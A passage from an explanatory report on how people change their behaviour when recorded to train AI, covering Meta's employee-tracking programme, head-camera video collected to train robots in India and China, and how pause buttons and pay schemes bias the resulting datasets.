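The proof's protection does not extend to the blurred case. Under its definition, people are teachers only if their actions help the learner reach the right result, and the money-minded players who reject 40 per cent of low offers hide what they care about. They may well believe that they are teaching, but they are teaching the AI how people ought to respond to a low offer, while the developer wants to know how these particular people do respond. Both a literal learner and one designed to assume helpful teachers will misinterpret their choices.

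The experiments of Treiman and colleagues don't show which case their players were in. The main result is a higher average rate of rejection, which appears in both the blurred and the sharpened columns. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to measure what each player does before anyone mentions an AI, then check whether training moves the most and least fairness-minded players closer together or further apart. They couldn't take the first measurement after training, because players who have trained an AI keep playing as if they were still training it.

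## Office computer work recorded to train agents at Meta

The players in the bargaining experiments knew that an AI would learn from their choices, and some could decline. In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began recording how its American employees used their work computers, and did not let them decline. Journalists have reported the demand for data and the staff's protests in detail. But nobody has published a measurement of whether employees worked differently, and Meta has not disclosed whether it trained a model on the recordings.

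### What Meta wanted from its employees' clicks

Meta wanted the data to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks, such as booking a meeting, by themselves. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta's models had trouble with small steps such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Text from the web is little help, because a finished page doesn't show what its author clicked on. Meta told employees in a memo that they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

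The recording tool, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. It also took occasional screenshots to give the AI context, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, because a click means little without a record of which button was under the cursor. Meta put the tool on the computers of full-time and contingent workers in the United States, but not on their phones. It ran only on approved applications, including Gmail, Google's chat service, the code editor VS Code and Meta's own AI assistant, Metamate, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta pauses controversial employee-tracking program after security review*.

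Meta's tool covered more than 200 applications and websites, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. It also captured emails and direct messages that employees abroad sent to American colleagues, so people could be recorded without having the tool on their own computers. Meta notified the employees abroad. European law restricts using data for purposes incompatible with the one for which it was collected, and a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB argued that feeding these messages to a model was such a use. Meta told the Irish regulator that neither European employees' data nor screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose".

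One employee thought MCI could teach a model much more than how to use menus. She analysed its log files with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and concluded that MCI was attached to Meta's existing security software, which gave it access to code changes, web addresses, copied text and when computers went to sleep. She wrote that Meta could use this data to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Other employees replicated her analysis. A Meta spokesperson called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about her specific claims, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

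The dispute matters for data quality as well as privacy. People seldom think about how they move a mouse towards a menu, so being recorded may hardly change it. It may have more effect on what they write to colleagues, which they think about carefully. If Meta wanted only behaviour like mouse movements, its data may have been close to how people work when they aren't recorded, but a model of the whole job would also depend on what they write.

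Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a leaked recording that the company wanted its own staff's data because "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things". He added that Meta's employees were on average considerably more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. His reasoning depends on employees working the same way when they are recorded.

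### From launch to suspension in two months

Meta announced the tool to employees in the week of 20 April. When an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. That same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave another 6,000 jobs unfilled. Bosworth had just described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

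Meta's spokesperson promised that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements* noted that no evidence had emerged of Meta breaking this promise, but the article appeared in the week of the launch, so there had been little time for evidence to emerge.

Employees started a petition demanding that Meta stop collecting computer-use data to train AI. In the text, which zeroonetwothree posted in *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, they complained that nobody had shown staff a completed privacy review, although Bosworth had told them that the project had passed one. The petition had more than 1,600 signatures in May and later passed 1,800. That is roughly 2 per cent of Meta's workforce of about 80,000, but a larger share of the Americans whom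 the tool recorded. Some people who objected may have been reluctant to sign during a round of layoffs.

Employees also complained that the tool drained laptop batteries and sent so much data that some people working at home used up a month's internet allowance within days. In June Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, announced that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also apply for a full exemption, but The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reported that Kasriel's memo gave no criteria for approval. The petition's supporters still wanted Meta to scrap the programme.

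Then a security notice revealed that anyone inside Meta could read employee data in 45,000 database tables. The tables held private conversations, transcriptions, staff performance information and the full text of instructions to AI systems. The petition had warned of this kind of exposure. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) attributes it to a fault in Meta's internal permissions, not an outside attack. Meta suspended MCI on 22 June and said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth admitted that the programme had not met the standards set in its own privacy review.

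The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that participation would be optional if Meta resumed the programme, and that the company had not explained how it had used the data it had already collected.

### What employees are known to have done

Employees signed the petition, posted criticism and jokes on internal forums, and asked for ways to avoid the recording. These documented protests changed Meta's policy, but they are not evidence that anyone wrote emails, edited code or moved between programs differently. Meta has also published no figures on how many people used the pause button, how often, or for what.

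Employees are still likely to change some of their behaviour. Bosworth, a Meta executive, told those worried about Gmail that it might be best not to check personal email on a work computer. Anyone who took this advice kept that activity out of the data Meta was collecting, and could use a phone instead. Losing private email would matter little for a model of office work, but employees may also have moved candid conversations about work to their phones, which would be a greater loss.

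The layoffs gave employees another reason to change how they worked. An employee who doubted Meta's promise about performance assessments might have tried to look busy, or avoided searching for help with a simple task. One who feared replacement might have kept a useful method off the screen, as the Chinese phone workers hid their better methods from managers. There is no public evidence that either happened at Meta, or that anyone deliberately spoiled the recordings. Employees could not refuse outright, unlike some Indian factory workers, who refused when their employers wanted to film them.

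There is clearer evidence of delegation, at least as company policy. Khaleej Times reported that Meta was urging staff to use AI agents for coding and other tasks, even where this slowed them down at first. A recording of an employee's screen would then show a person giving instructions to an AI and accepting or correcting its work. Such recordings would be of little use for learning how people write code by hand, but they would suit another of Bosworth's aims, which was for agents to learn from the points where employees "felt the need to intervene". This would be a deliberate feedback loop, in which people's corrections to one model train the next. But if an employee accepts the agent's work without checking it, the recording shows no intervention, and the next model may learn that the work was good.

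Meta may be able to measure how much its employees' behaviour changed after the launch. If the analysis of the log files was right, the company's security software was collecting some of the same information before April for another purpose, so researchers could compare how American employees used their computers before and after. They would also need a comparison group, because the layoffs began in the same period and could have changed how people worked on their own. European employees faced the layoffs but did not have the tool on their computers, so they would be a reasonable choice if privacy law allowed it. Following individuals through the MCI data would be harder, because Meta told staff that it had separated the data from their identities and could not look up one person's records.

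### How a pause button changes a dataset

A pause button protects employees' privacy, but it also removes some kinds of work from the recordings more than others. As an invented example, suppose employees work 1,000 hours, 100 of them involving something sensitive, such as a medical appointment or a complaint about a manager. They pause the recording for 80 per cent of the sensitive hours and 5 per cent of the rest.

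| | Sensitive work | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Hours paused | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Hours recorded | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Share of the record | 2.3% | 97.7% | 100% |

Sensitive work makes up 10 per cent of what people do but only 2.3 per cent of the record, even though the tool was running for 87.5 per cent of the time. The developer can count the missing hours but can't see what was in them. If employees had paused recording for 12.5 per cent of both sensitive and other work, the record would also be 875 hours long, but sensitive work would still make up 10 per cent of it. Recording more people wouldn't help, because a million hours of work with recording paused at the same rates would give the same 2.3 per cent.

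A developer who knew the pause rates, perhaps from an anonymous survey, could give the recorded hours more weight in training. Each recorded hour of sensitive work would count five times, since only one in five was recorded, and each other hour would count about 1.05 times. This would bring sensitive work back to 10 per cent of the total. But it works only if the recorded sensitive hours resemble the missing ones. If people leave the tool running while they book a dentist and pause it to complain about a manager, the weighted data will count each dentist booking five times and still contain no complaints.

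Pauses can also remove ordinary work from the record. If someone pauses the recording for five minutes to book an appointment and forgets to restart it, another 25 minutes of unrelated activity is lost. The record then jumps from one task to the middle of another. An agent learning what people do next would get a false sequence unless the developer marks the gap.

The pauses at Meta can't have had such a large effect on the full data. The tool ran for about nine weeks, and employees had the pause button for at most the last three. If they worked the same hours every week and paused at the invented rates for those three weeks, sensitive work would make up 7.7 per cent of the full record. That assumes they recorded everything before June, which is doubtful given the advice about Gmail.

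Even the larger bias matters only for some uses of the model. People book a dentist's appointment through the same menu as a meeting, so an agent that only needs to operate a calendar loses almost nothing. But an agent meant to help a personnel department would have few examples of the work it has to do or of how people handle a confidential message.

Making MCI optional could create a bigger gap in the recordings than the pause button did. Lawyers and personnel staff handle more confidential material than most employees, so they may be less willing to take part. If everyone in a department declined, the developer would have no recorded hours from it to reweight. The employees who volunteered might also differ from their colleagues in other ways, just as the bargaining players who chose to read about AI training may already have cared more about fairness.

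### People who worked so that an assistant could follow

Laboratory researchers can ask people directly how they adapt to a program that watches their screen. For *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built SpotMe, an assistant that took screenshots, listened to speech and logged mouse and keyboard activity. Every 15 seconds, it used data from the previous 30 seconds to choose whether to offer help, ask if help was welcome or stay silent.

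Sixteen people each took part in a session of about 90 minutes, including a questionnaire and an interview. For 40 to 55 minutes, they explored a public website with data on fatal police use of force in the United States with the help of an assistant, SpotMe, and had to think aloud as they worked. At first they only used the assistant. Then the researchers showed them a panel that listed what SpotMe had detected and why it had spoken or stayed silent. Finally, participants could change how readily it offered help and switch off its access to the screen, the microphone, or the mouse and keyboard.

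Two of the 16 participants changed their behaviour during the session. One highlighted text "on purpose", knowing that SpotMe looked for clicks. Another started asking leading questions after learning to expect a response to questions. Three more described how they would adapt if they switched off one of the inputs. One said that without the microphone they would have to click and scroll more deliberately, which would be tiring. Khan and colleagues call this legibility work and warn that it could interfere with people's thinking, because clicking and speaking are part of how people explore data as well as inputs for the assistant.

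The paper's abstract describes the changes as an effect of seeing what SpotMe used, but the researchers do not claim in their discussion that the panel caused them. Everyone saw the panel after using the assistant and before reaching the controls, so there was no comparison group without it. People also thought aloud while the system listened, which is not how most people work. A single session on the researchers' computer cannot show whether the changes would last, or whether people would make them on their own machines. With only two cases among 16 people, the true share in a similar group could plausibly be from 2 to 38 per cent.

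SpotMe's users also got something in return for making themselves understood, whereas Meta's tool, MCI, recorded people silently and offered them no help. Meta's employees therefore had little reason to highlight a sentence for the tool to notice. The study is a better guide to what might happen if Meta later put an agent on employees' screens and continued recording them. People might then highlight text to get the agent's attention, and a model trained on the new recordings could learn that highlighting is a request for help, even though most people highlight text to copy it.

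Participants were also fairly comfortable with being watched when they could control the result. Nine of the 16 left all three inputs on, and four of those nine set SpotMe to ask before helping or to stay silent. One participant wanted to leave the microphone on but have SpotMe ignore private conversations if a spouse came into the room. Such a filter would keep the ordinary work around a private conversation, which a 30-minute pause loses, but the conversation itself would still be missing from the data. The system would also have to process the conversation before ignoring it.

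SpotMe did not learn from the participants' behaviour, and the researchers cleared its temporary record before each new participant. The study therefore covers the change in behaviour but not its effect on a trained model.

### Whether people forget the recorder

The SpotMe study was too short to test whether these effects wear off as people forget the recorder and go back to working as usual. Meta's tool ran for two months, but flat batteries and used-up internet allowances kept reminding people of it, as did a pause button that they had to press again every half-hour.

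The longer cases give little support to the reply that people get used to being watched. The phone workers were used to an open factory floor but still hid their methods from managers, and truck drivers broke the hours rules less often as their first months with electronic logs went on. In both cases, the people watching could punish what they saw. People may be more likely to get used to being recorded when the record has no consequences for anyone, as Meta promised its staff. But Meta made that promise in the same week as the layoffs, and two months later employees learned that colleagues could have read their private conversations.

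If employees do forget they are being recorded, the developer can limit the damage by discarding early data. Suppose recording changes how employees do 20 per cent of their tasks in the first week, and this share halves each week. Over nine weeks, recording would affect 4.4 per cent of the recorded tasks, or 1.4 per cent if the first two weeks were discarded. But people can also get used to recording by making the changed behaviour routine. The share would then stay at 20 per cent, and discarding the early weeks would not reduce it.

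Comparing early and late recordings can reveal the first pattern, because people's behaviour would drift back towards what it was before. If the recordings look the same throughout, it may be that nobody changed, or that everyone changed on the first day and kept to the new behaviour, as the bargaining players did. A developer needs some record from before the announcement to tell these two cases apart.

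Forgetting about the recording can also harm employees, because someone who no longer thinks about the tool will not pause it before opening a medical letter. The data become more natural because the employee has stopped protecting their privacy. Fairness seems to require a company to remind its staff about the recording, but reminders make the data somewhat less natural.

### Buying office work instead of watching it

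Companies that don't want to record their own staff can pay outsiders. The Next Web reported that in January 2026 OpenAI was asking contractors to upload samples of real work. Scale AI, which sells training data, built its business on collecting data about how contractors carry out tasks. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the company and put its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI research. Wang had said in 2024 that there was no pool of valuable data for agents "just sitting around anywhere", so companies would have to produce it.

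Paid contributors usually know that they are producing data, and can agree to it on terms that Meta's employees never had. They also decide what to hand over. Someone who uploads a spreadsheet from a previous job will probably choose a good one, and may have to remove client names and figures. A model can learn from it what a finished spreadsheet looks like, but not which formula the author tried first and deleted, or which colleague they asked when the totals didn't match. Meta hoped to capture these parts of office work by recording people as they worked.

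## Factory and household work filmed to train robots

Office work leaves files behind, but folding a shirt leaves no record of how it was done. The web has enough text to train a language model, but little information about how hands move or what a person does when a sleeve slips. Robot developers have therefore begun to buy egocentric data, video and motion data recorded from the point of view of the person doing a task, usually with a camera on the head.

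Researchers have asked people to move differently for the camera, trained robots on the recordings and counted how often the robots succeeded. The evidence from factories, however, covers only the recording and how workers responded to it.

The main alternative to filming people is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while software records every command. The commands suit the robot exactly, but collecting them requires a robot, usually in a laboratory. In *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), recording one attempt at a task took 62 seconds on average by teleoperation and 40 seconds with a person wearing a headset. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, and she sold herself to robots"), a 2026 article by Yi Yuqin on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that an hour of teleoperation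 data sells in China for about 500 to 1,000 yuan, compared with 100 to 300 for an hour recorded without a robot.

### From a video to a joint angle

The model that controls a robot, which researchers call a policy, learns to choose actions from camera images, so each image in the training data must be labelled with the right action. In teleoperation, the label is the operator's command. A video of a person contains no commands, so developers have to calculate them.

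Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EGOWAM*, used camera glasses for this. Software first finds 21 points on each hand and the position and direction of the palm. It then removes the wearer's head movements, because a hand that stays still seems to move right when the head turns left. Let p be the palm's position and direction as seen from the glasses a moment later. Let T₁ convert what the glasses see at the start into coordinates fixed in the room, and let T₂ do the same for the later moment. The robot should learn

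T₁⁻¹ T₂ p.

Reading from the right, T₂ places the hand in the room, and T₁⁻¹ gives its position as seen from where the head started.

The software then reduces each arm to seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its direction and one for how far the robot's gripper should open. Shi and colleagues' robot hand only opens or closes, so they measured how much the person's fingers curved and counted the hand as closed when the average curve passed a set threshold. Li and colleagues slowed each second of human movement to a second and a half for the robot, because people work faster than teleoperated robots. Finally, a calculation called inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that put the robot's hand in the right place.

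The simplest way to use these labels is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to reproduce them. An error in an early step carries through to the joints. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a survey by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several sources of error, including hidden hands, uncertain distances and mistakes in tracking the camera. Even a robot that follows the right path can drop a cup, because video doesn't show how hard the person gripped it.

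### Hands in view, body still

One way to reduce these errors is to change how people move. Shi and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot using a system they call EgoHumanoid. In their published guidelines, they ask people demonstrating tasks for the robot to keep their hands visible to the head camera by changing how they approach and handle objects, "even when this deviates from the most natural human behavior".

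They should also keep their upper body fairly steady. People ordinarily sway as they walk, unlike the robot. The software works out walking commands from the movement of the waist, so it can mistake this sway for a change in speed or direction.

The third guideline is to hold the wrists consistently, because each label records how far the wrist has moved and turned since the previous frame. Suppose two people reach for the same cup, and one turns the wrist 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right. The pictures before the movement look almost identical, so a model that minimises squared error would learn the average, which is no turn, although neither person did that.

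The researchers accept that the guidelines restrict people's movements, but say the guidelines don't reduce the variety of places people can record in or slow down collection. The recordings improved the robot's performance. With 100 teleoperated episodes per task, the robot completed 59 per cent of the stages of its tasks in the laboratory, and adding 300 human episodes raised this to 78 per cent. In places where only people had made recordings, the figure rose from 31 to 82 per cent.

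The robot learned more from human recordings about where to go than about how to grasp. A policy trained only on these recordings pushed a cart to the right place in every trial, but then picked up a toy in only 5 per cent of trials. The pickup rate was 15 per cent with robot data alone and 60 per cent with both. The paper doesn't compare these demonstrators with others who moved as usual, so it can't show how much the guidelines contributed to these results.

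People who record at home can get similar instructions from an app. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reported that men and women across India film their domestic work for money. One of them, Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, straps a smartphone to her head and slices mangoes for just over two dollars per hour of video, according to Geo News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026). The newspaper Dawn quoted her as saying of the app, "It blares 'hands not detected' when I'm not recording properly." After she moves her hands back into view, a developer watching the video can't tell whether she would have worked that way without the alarm.

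Sriramyachandra sends her videos to Objectways, a data company with offices in the south Indian town of Karur. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes young men there who wear head cameras and work with robot-like claws in their hands. One screws bottle lids on and off, and the company repeats this about 100 times. The claws make people grip objects as a robot would, so the software has less to convert afterwards.

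### Lifting a cup as a robot would

Li and colleagues compared natural and adapted movement directly. One task was to turn a cup upright and place it on a saucer. People tend to hold the cup sideways, while the robot's gripper grasps it from the front. The researchers first recorded people doing the task naturally, then recorded a demonstrator who copied the robot's grasp and kept the camera still, at the robot's height.

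They also tested the opposite change on bagging groceries, a task where people and the robot already move alike. A demonstrator deliberately picked things up in an unusual way that the gripper couldn't copy, with large head movements.

The researchers trained several kinds of policy on these recordings. One used behaviour cloning, and another also learned to predict how points in the scene would move in three dimensions, after subtracting head movement. A cup rises in the same way whether a hand or a gripper lifts it, so this policy can learn from a person's effect on the cup even when the robot can't copy the person's grip. The table compares each policy's success rate with that of the same kind of policy trained only on robot data.

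| Human recordings added | Behaviour cloning | Policy that also predicts 3D motion |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, natural movement | Worse | Better |
| Cup, movement copied from the robot | Better | Better |
| Groceries, natural movement | Better | Better |
| Groceries, deliberately awkward movement | Worse | Better |

Adapted movement therefore helped behaviour cloning, but the policy that predicted 3D motion did equally well without it. What a policy predicted also made a large difference. After training on about 20 hours of natural recordings of the cup task, policies that predicted future video frames succeeded in 45 to 50 per cent of trials in familiar surroundings, while those that predicted 3D motion or more abstract image features succeeded in 70 to 90 per cent.

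Unfamiliar rooms were much harder. A policy that learned only actions from the human recordings never succeeded there, and one that learned only 3D motion from them succeeded in one of ten trials. The familiar settings had 20 trials each, so small differences there could also be due to chance.

In the cup experiment, the demonstrator changed the grasp and the viewpoint together, so the results can't show which change helped behaviour cloning. Keeping the head still probably helps by itself, since the policies that predicted video frames or image features also improved with the adapted recordings. The awkward grocery recordings show only that behaviour cloning fails when human and robot movements differ too much. They aren't evidence about ordinary behaviour, because nobody packs a bag that way.

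### How much people turn their heads

Other researchers leave people's movements alone and make the adjustments in software. For *EGOWILD2DEX* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026), people wore head cameras while doing real, unscripted tasks in homes, factories, pharmacies and other ordinary places. The resulting dataset, EgoWild, has 539 hours of video. The wearers turned their heads by an average of 15.93 degrees a second, compared with 4.19 in an earlier dataset, EgoDex, and 4.62 in another, EgoVerse.

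This comparison doesn't isolate how much a recording protocol makes people hold still, because the people in the three datasets were doing different things in different places. Someone searching a pharmacy shelf turns their head more than someone working at a table, whatever the instructions. EgoWild's participants also knew they were wearing cameras, so even 15.93 may not reflect how much they turn their heads when nobody is recording. To measure a protocol's effect, researchers would have to record the same people doing the same tasks with and without it.

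Lin and colleagues' other results support using both natural and adapted recordings. A model trained on EgoWild made smaller prediction errors than one trained on EgoDex, although EgoDex has 1.76 times as many episodes. The researchers attribute this to EgoWild's greater variety of places, objects, viewpoints and ways of working. But they found that a robot also needs recordings closer to its own situation. They tested this with a two-armed robot that had to cut the tape on a parcel, open it and take out a bouquet.

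| Training data | Successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 0 |
| Robot demonstrations and EgoWild | 2 |
| Robot demonstrations and human demonstrations of the task | 4 |
| All three | 7 |
| All three, plus recordings of a person correcting the robot's mistakes | 9 |

Half of the human demonstrations of the task came from people in rooms laid out like the robot's, and half from people wearing sensor gloves in front of the robot's camera set-up. These demonstrations seem to have helped more than the 539 hours of recorded everyday life did, though the difference between two and four successes could be chance. The demonstrations also showed the exact task, so their advantage may have little to do with how people moved.

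Software can correct for some of the head movement. Lin and colleagues' robot opened the parcel in 60 per cent of trials when they used the demonstrators' pictures unchanged, and in 90 per cent when they first warped the pictures to look more like the robot's view. But warping can't restore an object that left the picture when the person looked away.

Alibaba's *λ0* (2026) also relies on software to adapt human movement, here for the whole body. Its 500 hours of recordings come from people who knew which activity to do but could choose their own path, posture and grip. Software then scaled each person's skeleton to the height of a G1, corrected the joints, replayed the movement and adjusted the commands. In a test on 50 tasks, the later stages reduced the average error in the robot's hand position from 17 centimetres to under 4. When a person's hands were hidden, the researchers kept the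 body movement and left the hand movement blank rather than guess it. The robot's average progress on real tasks rose from 60 per cent without these recordings to 80 per cent with all of them.

Better sensors can also reduce the need to keep hands in view. Lin and colleagues put a tracker on each hand, which cut the typical error in locating a fingertip from 4.2 centimetres to 0.7. The staffing company Instawork has launched a system in India with cameras on the head, chest and wrists. *Instawork launches wearable robot data system in India* (Salivio, 2026) says workers can wear it during normal shifts. The system also includes a backpack computer, which may change how people move in other ways.

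### A translation for another body

Whether adapted movement counts as distortion is hard to judge, because human hands differ from robot grippers. If a company wants a robot to put cups on saucers, the sideways hold is of little use to a policy that can only copy it. A person who grasps the cup from the front is translating the task for another body, much as the demonstrators in the coloured-tile experiment took detours to teach a learner. The cup results are the best evidence for seeing adapted movement as translation. Leaving out the sway of a human walk also seems a fair translation, since the robot has to balance in its own way.

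The rule about visible hands is harder to defend as translation, because it can remove skills the robot needs. People often work with hidden hands, as when they feel for a phone in a bag or reach behind a pipe. A sewing machinist can tell by touch whether two pieces of cloth have slipped. If people replace these methods with ones a camera can record, a robot will learn to depend on sight. That may suit a robot without a sense of touch, but developers are trying to give robots human dexterity, and they most need examples of this kind of work.

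An adapted recording is also less useful for other robots. A front grasp suits a gripper with two jaws, but a later robot with five fingers might do better with the sideways hold. Developers can convert a natural recording for each new robot, but they can't recover the natural grasp from an adapted one. Adapted movement therefore makes sense for teaching one robot a known task, but is a worse choice for a large collection that many robots will use. If a collection mixed natural and adapted recordings, developers would need to know which people had followed instructions, just as a learner needs to know whether a person is teaching it.

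Even when human movements are translated well for a robot, they may have been recorded in a setting unlike the one where it will work. Objectways has a floor furnished like a three-bedroom house, where a woman films herself chopping onions in a fake kitchen. Most clients for household recordings are American, so the company also pays Americans to film their housework. Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy, an Objectways employee, told NPR that many Indians eat from steel plates, which survive a drop, so a robot that learned to handle them could smash the ceramic plates common in American homes.

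### Factory cameras without an explanation

Many factory workers have had no chance to adapt their movements for a robot because nobody told them the recordings would train one. At a textile factory in Karur, NPR met Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month and was packing aprons with a GoPro on her head. It was the third time the company had told her to wear one, but she learned from NPR's reporter that the recordings were meant to train robots. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reported that thousands of Indian factory workers wear such cameras, and that many fear surveillance and losing their jobs.

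Keeping the robot secret from workers may not make the recordings more natural. Workers who haven't heard of the robot can't try to teach it, but they still know about the camera and may suspect that a manager will watch the video. The phone workers in southern China hid their better methods from managers for this reason. No study appears to have compared how Indian factory workers move with and without the cameras.

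The best-documented resistance was at two garment factories near Delhi, run by the unrelated companies Pearl Apparel and Pearl Global. Anumeha Yadav interviewed 20 of their workers for an openDemocracy report, which The Wire republished. For two weeks in late March and early April 2026, the factories had workers wear head cameras from a start-up called Egolab.AI. Personnel staff said the cameras would show clients the quality of the work, which would bring in orders and pay rises. Some tailors didn't believe this, so they opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and conversations.

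The workers had good reason to think the cameras were also there to assess them. Egolab offered factories free reports on how employees spent their time, and in a sample report it complained that 51 per cent of idle time was "socialising". The workers' compensation was a carton of mango drink. Egolab told factories that workers joined voluntarily and could withdraw at any time, but the workers said supervisors kept telling them to put the cameras back on.

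When asking to stop didn't work, workers quietly left the cameras off, or repeatedly took them off and put them back on to make the footage useless. A manager at Pearl Apparel said "not even one worker wore it all eight hours". Most of those who took the camera off to go to the toilet didn't put it back on, so the footage probably shows more of the time before the first break than of the rest of the shift. Unlike what the phone workers did, leaving a camera on a table doesn't teach a false method, though it records nothing useful.

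Both factories dropped the trial after two weeks without explanation. The spoiled footage may have been the reason, but workers had also complained that the cameras were hot and caused headaches. Workers at Pearl Global had also stopped work twice in a dispute over wages. There is no public evidence that anyone used any of the footage to train a robot.

Yi describes a Chinese clothing factory where workers were much more willing to wear cameras. They received an extra 10 yuan an hour, a little under $1.50, and soon almost all of them wore the cameras. Pay may explain some of the difference, but two examples can't show how much. Many of the Chinese workers also didn't know or care where the videos went.

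### What pay per usable hour selects for

Payment creates its own bias when it depends on how much footage a company accepts. Yi tried a Chinese platform called Mifeng Pai, which rents cameras to the public and pays 20 yuan per usable hour, though bonuses for recording a lot in a day can raise this to 45 yuan. The platform can reject video if something blocks the lens, the movement doesn't meet its standard or the task is unfinished. Yi filmed half an hour of wiping tables and other everyday tasks. The platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan.

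Renting the camera normally costs about 39 yuan a day, so someone on the basic rate needs almost two usable hours a day to cover it. This gives people a strong reason to avoid tasks if the platform might reject the video. In an invented example, people spend 70 of every 100 hours of housework on chores that keep their hands in view, such as wiping tables, and 30 on chores that often hide them, such as emptying deep cupboards. The platform accepts 90 per cent of the first kind of video and 40 per cent of the second. At 20 yuan per usable hour, an hour of filming earns 18 yuan for wiping tables and 8 for emptying cupboards. People who notice this may spend 90 of every 100 hours of filming on the first kind of chore and 10 on the second.

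| | Hands in view | Hands often hidden | Share with hands often hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of ordinary housework | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Usable hours if people film all of it | 63 | 12 | 16% |
| Usable hours if people film what pays | 81 | 4 | 4.7% |

The platform's reviewers cause the first drop, and the people filming cause the second. If the platform kept count of the videos it rejected, it could partly correct for the first drop by reweighting, as with the paused office recordings. To correct for the second, it would have to find out how much time people ordinarily spend on each chore. It has little reason to try, because it now gets 85 usable hours from every 100 instead of 75.

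Rejecting unfinished tasks may also remove useful mistakes. A person who drops a lid and picks it up again shows how to recover, but one who gives up produces a video that the platform may reject. In Lin and colleagues' parcel test, ten short recordings of a person correcting the robot raised its successes from seven to nine out of ten. Those recordings corrected the robot's own mistakes, so human mistakes might be less useful, but a collection of flawless chores would contain no mistakes of either kind.

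Hourly pay also doesn't reward speed. Someone who wipes a table slowly and clearly earns as much as someone who does it quickly, and is less likely to have the video rejected. A machinist with a daily quota has a reason to work fast, so two recordings of the same job may differ because of how the company pays. The data company's customers can then reject videos that the platform accepted, which adds another round of selection.

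### Millions of hours

Companies are now collecting far more of this data than the research datasets contain. The American start-up Memories.ai says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of its platform's beta test, and it aims for more than 10 million by March 2027 (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). Yi reports similar figures from other companies. Mifeng, the company behind the platform Yi tried, announced in August that it had produced over a million hours. Brett Adcock, the founder of the robot maker Figure, said in October that people in 112 countries had uploaded 37.5 million videos to its Index platform. The Chinese retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people.

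These are the companies' own counts of what they have collected or hope to collect, and robots have learned from much less. Nvidia trained its robot model GR00T-N1.7 on over 20,000 hours of egocentric video. It used more than 400,000 hours, along with other data, for GR00T 2, which it released on 9 November 2026. As Nvidia increased the egocentric data from none to the full amount, the robot's average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

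More video helps, but it doesn't replace recordings suited to the task. When Lin and colleagues gave GR00T-N1.7 another 100 robot demonstrations for each of their three tasks, it failed in all 30 trials. Their own system, trained on far less everyday video but many more demonstrations of the tasks themselves, succeeded in 29. Variety also matters. Shi and colleagues kept the number of human recordings at 300 and changed only how many places they came from. In a room new to the robot, its score on a rubbish-disposal task rose from 75 per cent with recordings from one place to 82.5 per cent with recordings from three. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Yi that repeating one video 100,000 times would add hardly any useful information. A platform that pays millions of people to wipe tables with their hands in view could also collect many hours of video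 that add little.

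## Doctors who speak and write for the medical record

People who film chores for robots keep their hands where a camera can see them. Similarly, some doctors now say aloud what they see and feel during an examination so that software can write it down. Researchers have documented how this changes doctors' speech and notes, and hospitals have trained models on medical notes, but no study appears to have examined how these changes affect a trained model.

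### Half the words were copied

Doctors rarely start a hospital note from a blank page. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* describes a template that automatically creates sections, including ones for allergies, medications, examination findings and laboratory results. Doctors can also copy yesterday's note and update what has changed.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that 50.1 per cent of the 33 billion words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from the same author's notes and half from other people's. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* cites an older study of 1,670 notes, in which 54 per cent of the text in progress notes was redundant. In sign-out notes, which doctors write for whoever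 takes over, the figure was 78 per cent.

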